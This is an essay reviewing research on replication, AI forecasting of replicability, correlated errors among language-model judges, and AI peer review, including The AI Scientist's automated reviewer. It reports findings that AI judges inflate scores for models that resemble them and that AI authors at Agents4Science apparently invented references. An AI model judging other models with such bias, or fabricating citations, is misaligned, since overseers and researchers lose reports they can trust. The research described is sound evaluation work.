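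The criteria disagree partly because two studies often contain too little information to show whether a replication succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found in numerical tests that such criteria could not reliably determine this at typical sample sizes. The paper then combines each SCORE original with its replication, correcting for bias in the original. The combined estimates are much closer to the replication than to the original, and between 59% and 81% of the pairs still show some effect, depending on the method. Published claims in these fields are therefore more trustworthy about whether an effect exists than about its size, and later work that relies on the published size will often expect too large an effect.

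A single replication doesn't settle whether a claim is true. It may fail because of bad luck, a flaw in the new study or an unnoticed difference between the two groups of people. It may also succeed because both studies share a flaw, like OPERA's loose cable or a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

### New analyses of old data

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) also reports results from SCORE's reproductions and robustness checks. The reproduction team looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24%. When the team reran the analyses of 143 papers, it got roughly the published numbers for 74% and exactly those numbers for 54%. These figures were 91% and 77% when the team had both data and code from the original researchers, and 38% and 11% when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

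Recent papers have the same weakness. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 that independent teams tried to reproduce. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. Most of the difficulty came from steps before the final analysis, such as cleaning the data and deciding whom to exclude, which a finished paper seldom describes in full.

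To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. About a third of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Their conclusions varied less: 74% agreed with the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

Neither check can expose a fluke in the sample, because both reuse the original data. In SCORE, 74% of reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only 49% of papers replicated on new data. The two figures come from different selections of papers, so the gap is approximate. Another of the programme's papers found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related, so doing well on one check doesn't justify skipping another.

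This matters for automated research because checks that reuse old data are the easiest to automate. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had language models reanalyse the data of 180 published studies and concluded that models can support systematic audits but not replace expert judgment. Such audits could cover far more papers than people can and would catch many coding errors, but not flukes in the data.

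### Forecasts by experts and by AI systems

Two SCORE teams asked people to predict which claims would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, so the price served as a probability. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim before giving estimates. Together, the teams assessed 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

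Both methods ranked a claim that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. As yes-or-no predictions, the market's forecasts were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups' 68%. These are medians over several ways of calculating the forecast, and the best versions reached 76% for the market and 78% for the groups. Experts clearly predict better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. But with only 37 outcomes, a measured accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

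Experts also tend to overestimate how many studies will replicate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that traders in markets on classic psychology experiments expected 70% to replicate, and 57% did. Earlier markets had overestimated the rate by 14 points on average. Chandrashekar and colleagues see forecasts as a complement to replications and think running the replication is much more informative.

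The AI systems did worse. Three teams built them, using methods that included models of a paper's measurable features and simulated markets with artificial traders. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

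The teams had many expert judgments and few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict what experts would think. This may partly explain the systems' failure, because a system can predict expert opinion fairly well by learning which papers look respectable, without having any information about which ones are right. The systems also predate current language models, so their failure is little evidence of what AI can do now.

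### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025, the Center for Open Science, which had coordinated the replications, opened a public contest to find out whether other automated methods could do better. Its first results appear in the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they received its text, details of the article and statistics such as the effect size and p-value. They then estimated the probability that the claim would replicate, before the outcomes were published.

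The organisers graded these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast for a claim, and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, because every forecast is off by 0.5. Random numbers between 0 and 1 score about 0.33, which is worse because some fall near 1 for claims that did not replicate or near 0 for claims that did. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the claim replicates and 0.81 if it does not.

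The score has three components. Uncertainty measures how hard the task is and peaks at 0.25, when half of the claims replicate. Resolution, which lowers the score, measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. Calibration measures whether, for example, claims with a forecast of 70% replicate 70% of the time, and poor calibration raises the score.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
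|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with a known outcome | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the highest-scored and lowest-scored fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round one, every team beat random numbers, but none beat a constant forecast of 0.5. The organisers then released the outcomes for training, and the Center for Open Science reports that in round two the best model from each of the fifteen teams scored below 0.25. About 78% of the claims in the top fifth of forecasts replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. Half of the teams were new, so better entrants may account for some of the improvement, but the extra training data probably helped too.

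Round three, published in August 2026, used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The Center for Open Science found that the models could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate, with 61% of the top fifth replicating and 29% of the bottom fifth. But the models were less well calibrated than before. Only eight of the fifteen teams beat 0.25, and claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The organisers suggest that teams had grown used to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds, but caution that 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions.

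These comparisons slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which nobody could have identified before the outcomes were known. The organisers also think 0.25 is far too easy a standard for practical use and want models that consistently score below 0.20. Even 0.20 is a modest standard, because a forecaster who gives every claim either a 72% or a 28% chance, and is right about 72% of the time, reaches it.

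### Agents that attempt a replication

An AI system could also carry out a replication itself. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work AI agents can do, using 39 SCORE studies that people had already tried to replicate, 20 successfully and 19 unsuccessfully. An agent had to extract the details of the claim from the paper, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim had replicated. Agents received the correct data for the analysis even if their own search had failed, so that the failure would not affect later steps.

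With OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent scored 95 out of 100 for running the analysis but did much worse at finding data. For the 19 studies whose new data were on the web, it found at least one of the right sources for 12 but all the right sources for only 3. Its final verdict matched the human team's in 30 of the 39 studies (77%).

The agent had the correct data in all nine mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues trace wrong decisions to the agent departing from the plan, making coding errors and misreading results. For example, translating a program from another language into Python made it more likely to run but could change the numbers. The agent agreed with the human team less often when it had to write the analysis without that team's code. New data can correct a false belief only if the analysis is sound, so an automated replication needs its own checks.

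GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer agents would probably find more of the data. But nearly half of the 39 studies were experiments, for which the human teams had to recruit participants and collect new responses, and better searching can't find data that nobody has collected yet. The benchmark left out recruitment and data collection, which are usually the slow and expensive part of replication.

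### Could a forecaster replace replication?

These results don't rule out a serious argument against relying on replication. Replication is slow, only a tiny share of published claims have been replicated, and most never will be. For those claims, the practical alternative to a forecast is no information. If AI systems could predict replication results accurately enough, a research pipeline might skip most replications and spend the money on new questions.

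AI forecasting has improved quickly enough to make this plausible. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a second benchmark, though it relies on human forecasts from 2024 and warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

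Two papers also tested directly whether models can predict the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had a model simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments and used the simulated answers to predict 469 effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only results that came out after each model's training data ended.

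OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 such forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, and 62% lower in the trials where Vivalt could subtract the noise in the results. The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty, since their errors tended to be larger where they had given a wider range. Vivalt asks what research gains by confirming results if they are this predictable.

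These predictions were much better than those in the replication contest, and differences between the tasks may explain why. Vivalt's models read a full study plan, while the contest teams had little more than a sentence and some statistics about each claim. The contest also included only claims that had already come out positive, which removed many of the easy cases. Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. Even so, her results are good evidence that AI can predict at least some experiments.

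The remaining errors are unevenly spread. Astra's mean error, 0.098, was nearly twice its median, and Vivalt finds that a few papers account for much of the models' squared error. Most effects were small and close to the forecast, but a minority were far off. Experiments are most useful for finding these surprising results. For example, a forecaster trained on 1980s cardiology would have had little reason to predict that drugs that steadied the heartbeat would kill patients.

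Suppose that half of 1,000 claims would replicate and that a forecaster is right about nine in ten of them, far better than anyone managed in SCORE. A pipeline that accepts every claim with a favourable forecast would accept 500, of which 50 would fail. That is far fewer than the 500 failures from accepting all 1,000. But nothing in the pipeline identifies which 50 would fail, and if they cluster in one topic that the forecaster misjudges, most of the claims accepted on that topic could be wrong.

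Asking the same model again does not help. When Vivalt repeated Astra's forecasts, the two sets correlated at 0.99. Adding other models may not help much either. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best nearly matched them. Choosing the best forecasters requires a record of questions with known answers.

On Metaculus those answers arrive whether or not anyone makes a forecast, because elections take place and companies publish their sales, but a replication has an outcome only if someone runs it. If replications stopped, developers could still train on old outcomes, but these would become less representative as methods and topics changed. The contest's third round was a small example of this problem, as a new subject and a lower replication rate were enough to make the models overconfident. The organisers noticed only because they had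 41 new replications to compare with the forecasts. The overconfidence was worst among the claims with the highest forecasts, which are the ones a pipeline would be most likely to leave untested.

Scoring forecasters against the published literature instead would reward wrong answers. In SCORE, the typical published effect was 0.25 and the typical replication found 0.10, so a forecaster that had learned to predict the smaller figure would score worse despite being closer to the truth. A forecaster scored against the literature on candidate genes for depression would have learned to expect effects that do not exist. Scoring forecasts against expert opinion has the weakness that Rajtmajer and colleagues ran into, and scoring them against other models would only measure agreement between models.

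New randomised trials are a better source of answers, provided researchers register their plans in advance and report the results whatever they are. Vivalt used such trials, which would continue even if nobody repeated an old study. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, due to open in December 2026, will score forecasts of social science trials as their results arrive during 2027. Such scoring could keep forecasters well tested in fields that run many trials, but it depends on a steady supply of experiments and would not reveal how often older published claims are wrong.

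So forecasts can help choose what to test, and can replace some replications while others continue. If a forecaster gives a group of claims a 95% chance of replicating and the true rate is 80%, repeating 100 of them at random would produce about 20 failures instead of 5, which is easy to notice. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka apply the same principle within a single experiment. They consider simulated participants too unreliable to replace people, but show that combining a model's predictions with real responses can make an estimate more precise. The real responses show how far off the predictions are, so researchers can correct for the error.

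## How often AI reviewers miss the same errors

Peer reviewers, like forecasters, judge a study without repeating it, but they can also point to specific flaws that someone else can check. Conferences and journals have begun to use AI models for this work. How much a panel of AI reviewers improves on a single one depends on how often they miss the same errors. Researchers have measured this for language models in general and, more recently, for reviews of scientific papers.

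### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

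Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong according to the answer key. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, sometimes because the question was flawed. Some of the measured overlap in errors is therefore agreement on correct answers.

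Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used strong models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions where its own answer was wrong.

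### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to an option and adds up the products over all options. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

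c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × [average of 1/(k − 1)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The product a₁a₂ is the chance that both models are right, and the rest is the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

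Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 85, only one is right on 10, and they give the same wrong answer to the last 5. They agree on 90% of the questions, but equally accurate, unrelated models would agree on 81.3%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and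 the small Qwen model 41%. Barring models from judging their own work would not fully remove this bias, because judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

### Newer models and mixed panels

In 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of three leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons between two answers, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. By the effective-number formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges.

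Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models counted as about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The panel did no better than its best single member, though identifying that member requires known answers. Panels of ten people counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, but the comparison with models is approximate because Kohli treated the people as interchangeable and used their majority view to define the right answer.

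AI models' errors are also correlated on numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of fifteen small models on rough-estimate questions have a correlation of about 0.65 when extreme values are given less weight. Similar training text, misleading questions, or mistakes in the answer key could each explain the correlated errors, and the data do not distinguish between these causes.

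An obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors on those claims, ρ, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower ρ to 0.26, which would reduce that share to 8.2%. If the replacement instead accepts only 10% of false claims and ρ stays at 0.36, the share falls to 6.3%.

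Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. A different company's model is therefore a good second checker mainly if it is also accurate.

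Mixing strong and weak models adds independence but can reduce accuracy. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were not much better than the small ones, and the mixed panel did best.

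Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. In written answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It cannot expose a false belief that both models hold consistently, because they will accept the false statement and reject the true one.

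### AI reviews at two conferences

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence was the first major conference to give every paper under full review an AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the significance of the results. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews carried no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

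Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, of which 2,009 rated an AI review and the rest a human one. On a five-point scale, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, in spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

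These are volunteers' opinions, so they do not show how many of the reported errors were real. For a more direct test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45% of those.

AAAI used one system to review every paper. If that system cannot detect some type of error, it will miss that error wherever it occurs in the 22,977 papers, and a survey of individual reviews would not reveal the pattern. The papers also had human reviews, which limited this risk.

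Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, had AI systems as both main authors and reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 253 papers on a scale of 1 to 6. The average correlation between their scores was 0.48. Their scores could correlate even if their errors did not, because all three should score a good paper higher than a bad one.

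Gemini was a much more generous reviewer than GPT-5, with an average score of 4.2 compared with 2.3. Human experts then scored the 79 papers with the highest AI averages. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7, although choosing papers the AI reviewers liked would itself widen the gap for a generous reviewer. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

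The organisers also had software search the web for every reference. Of the 253 papers, 142 had at least one reference that the software could not find, which suggests that an AI author had invented it. Such a search can make mistakes, but it does not depend on whether a title sounds plausible to a language model, so it was a more independent check than a fourth AI reviewer would have been.

### Forty-five scientists rate the reviews

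Neither conference had specialists judge whether individual criticisms were right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. These came from the journals' published human reviews and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the pre-review manuscripts and any supplementary files and code. The team blocked the publishers' websites so the models could not look up the human reviews.

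The scientists, each working in their own subfield, judged whether a criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They rated significance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for those that were also at least slightly significant. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top rating on all three |
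|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% received top ratings on every criterion, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The other two models had smaller leads that could be due to chance. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more significant.

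The comparison may favor the models because the team limited each AI review to five criticisms. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the models, but a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the weakest, which raises the share of good ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least equal to the best human's 49% of the time, and the other two models' about 30% of the time. That is still a strong result, because the best human was the best of up to three specialists chosen by a journal.

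The team also compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Two criticisms overlapped if they made the same point about the same part of the paper, even if the evidence differed. For two AI reviewers, 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms overlapped, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Because there were 65,704 pairs, the team used GPT-5.4 to do the matching and corrected the results for its error rate on a sample that people had labelled.

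These percentages exaggerate the difference because they count pairs of criticisms, and longer reviews produce many more pairs. With 4.2 criticisms per AI review, 21% means that an average AI criticism has about 0.9 matches in another AI's review. With 8.8 criticisms per human review, 3% means about 0.3 matches. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as people do, not seven times. The limit of five probably also increases the overlap between AI reviews, since it pushes every model towards the most prominent problems.

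The first AI reviewer adds something to a human panel. It raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, close to the 26% that a second human raised. About a quarter of AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Further AI reviewers add less. Three together raised 46% of a human reviewer's points, compared with the 61% expected if each had found 27% independently.

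### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, reports a more favourable result for panels. He planted ten errors, such as faulty statistics, unsupported causal claims and poor measures, in each of ten open-access psychology papers. Models found nearly all the errors in a first version, so he made the test harder by also deleting information that a careful reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. He then ran the papers through versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, as well as two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

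GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71 of the 100, and Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. This is good evidence for using several different models instead of running one repeatedly. Using several is also cheap, since GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper.

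Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar but smaller gain in eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. Their best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and the same review software caught 83.3% when the results from six different models were combined. Most of the variety in the comments came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.7 added little, commenting on less than one paragraph per paper that no other model had picked out.

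In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that these were missing. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

Seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven systems, more than would be expected if the systems' misses were independent. Under that assumption, only about two errors would have escaped even the five best systems, taking one from each supplier. So even the strongest evidence for pooling shows that the systems miss some of the same errors. Some errors are harder to find than others, though, which would explain part of this gap even if the models were not similar.

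Litvak did not measure false positives. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including many duplicates. GPT-5.5 made 512 on its best run. If 14% of those 512 were wrong, as the scientists found for GPT-5.2's much shorter reviews of other papers, an editor would have about 70 false positives alongside the 71 planted errors. The original papers also had flaws, so many of the remaining comments may have been useful.

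False positives are a problem in practice. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues put their review tool online and examined the 283 comments that users had marked as unhelpful. An AI model classified 39% of these as false positives and another 17% as trivial. Overall, users who voted liked more comments than they disliked.

Litvak also acknowledges that he did not check all 100 errors by hand and that a language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error. Because the test used only 100 errors from one field, small differences between systems mean little, but the gain from pooling is too large for the limited sample to explain.

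### Why overlapping reviewers can still add to each other

AI reviewers can repeat each other far more than people do and still find many more errors together than alone. Suppose a paper contains 100 errors. Every model finds the 40 easiest, no model finds the 7 hardest, and each model has a 60% chance of finding each of the other 53, independently of the other models. One model then finds about 72 errors. Any two models find about 59 of the same errors, so most of the second model's findings repeat the first's. Yet three models together find about 90, and adding more brings the total close to the maximum of 93.

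The length of the reviews also matters. Models limited to five criticisms mostly report the same obvious problems, while Litvak's systems made 12 to 70 comments per paper, enough to include problems that only one of them had noticed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues later built an automated version of their test and found that GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the good human criticisms when limited to five of its own, and 42% when allowed fifteen. The share of its criticisms that were good did not fall, though an AI model did the grading in this version.

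The benefit of pooling reviews depends on how a pipeline combines them. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it, but a majority vote would discard errors that only one model found. The case for pooling is therefore strongest when the models produce objections for someone to check.

An objection is often much easier to check than an approval. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, and the scientist rating this criticism could point to the lines where the paper did so. To check an approval, a reader would have to look for every error that the reviewer might have missed. A pipeline can tolerate many wrong objections if they are easy to settle, for example by rereading a passage or rerunning the code.

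### What planted errors cannot measure

To plant an error, a researcher changes a paper presumed to be sound. The original paper is the standard, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a mistake that was already in it, and scores do not drop even if every reviewer misses that mistake.

For example, someone could have planted errors in a 1980s paper on encainide by changing the number of heartbeats or removing the control group, and good reviewers would have found them. But the paper's real problem was the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, which was there before any errors were planted. Similarly, a planted-error test on studies of depression genes might have included a wrong p-value, but probably not a sample of 345 people, because samples of that size were normal.

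The source of the errors adds a further bias. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues used one language model to write their errors and another to filter them, and warn that this may favour the kinds of mistakes that language models notice. They judged 33 of a sample of 40 to be real errors, but this doesn't show that the errors resemble those scientists make. Litvak spread his errors evenly over many categories because nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. If omissions are more common in practice than in his test, the systems would miss more than 7%.

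Expert ratings do not solve this problem, because experts hold their field's assumptions too. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, experts complained most often that AI reviewers did not know what a field accepts as normal. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, and the expert called this irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internally. The expert was probably right that this was no reason to hold up the paper. But in 2005, a specialist might also have dismissed an objection to small samples in studies of depression genes because such samples were normal in the field. An AI reviewer trained not to criticise accepted practices would be more useful to authors but less likely to question a mistaken convention.

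People may be better than AI reviewers at raising doubts about a paper's novelty, scope or overall argument. In a comparison by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on these topics.

A better benchmark would use papers whose claims are later tested, because new data would then supply the right answer. The old cases are of little use because their outcomes are in current models' training data, so a model could object to encainide from memory. Researchers would have to collect AI reviews of new papers, run the replications or trials afterwards, and count how often the reviewers had objected to the claims that failed.

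## The AI Scientist: software that runs, writes up and reviews its own studies

In most of those tests, people wrote the papers and language models only judged them. In The AI Scientist, language models also propose the idea, write the code, choose which results to pursue and draft the paper. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. *Nature* published their paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in March 2026.

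The system studies only machine learning, where an experiment is a program that trains a model and measures how well it works. The system runs these programs, and their output can contradict what a language model predicted. Its research is grounded in experiment only to the extent that this output determines what the papers claim.

### From idea to manuscript

A user names a research area, and a language model generates ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system searches a database of published papers and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work. In version 1, a person supplies working code for the system to modify. Version 2 writes its own code and tries many variants of an experiment in a branching search. The system tries to repair any program that crashes, and a model that can read images checks the plots from programs that run.

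The system searches in four stages: it gets a prototype to run, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model looks at the results of all the branches and picks the best one to continue from. According to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the second stage ends when the new code beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose just after proposing the idea. According to the main text, it instead ends when training has settled and the code has run on at least two datasets.

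The system also repeats some experiments with different random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. These runs, which the developers call replications, can reveal a lucky result but not a mistake in the code, which is the same in every run.

A language model then condenses the experiment log into a summary, and a model writes the paper from the summary and the figures. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. The finished paper goes to the last component, the Automated Reviewer.

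### The Automated Reviewer against human decisions

The Automated Reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini model, given the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It reads a paper's text, writes five reviews from the same prompt, and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Litvak's repeated runs of one model showed that samples like these are worth much less than independent opinions.

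The developers compared the reviewer's decisions with the actual decisions at ICLR, another leading conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, plus a set from 2025 that o4-mini could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark came from NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

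| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, but it errs toward accepting papers, while people err toward rejecting them. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Out of 100 such submissions, the software would approve about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. The developers could have made it stricter. When they told it to reject papers if unsure, a single review accepted 18% of the papers the conference had rejected, instead of 45%, and balanced accuracy hardly changed.

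Even at a stricter setting, the test would still measure how closely the software's decisions match a conference's, and neither the conference nor the software repeated any experiments. An automated reviewer could match every decision and still accept every false result that human reviewers accept. SCORE's automated forecasters had the same weakness because their developers designed them to predict expert opinion.

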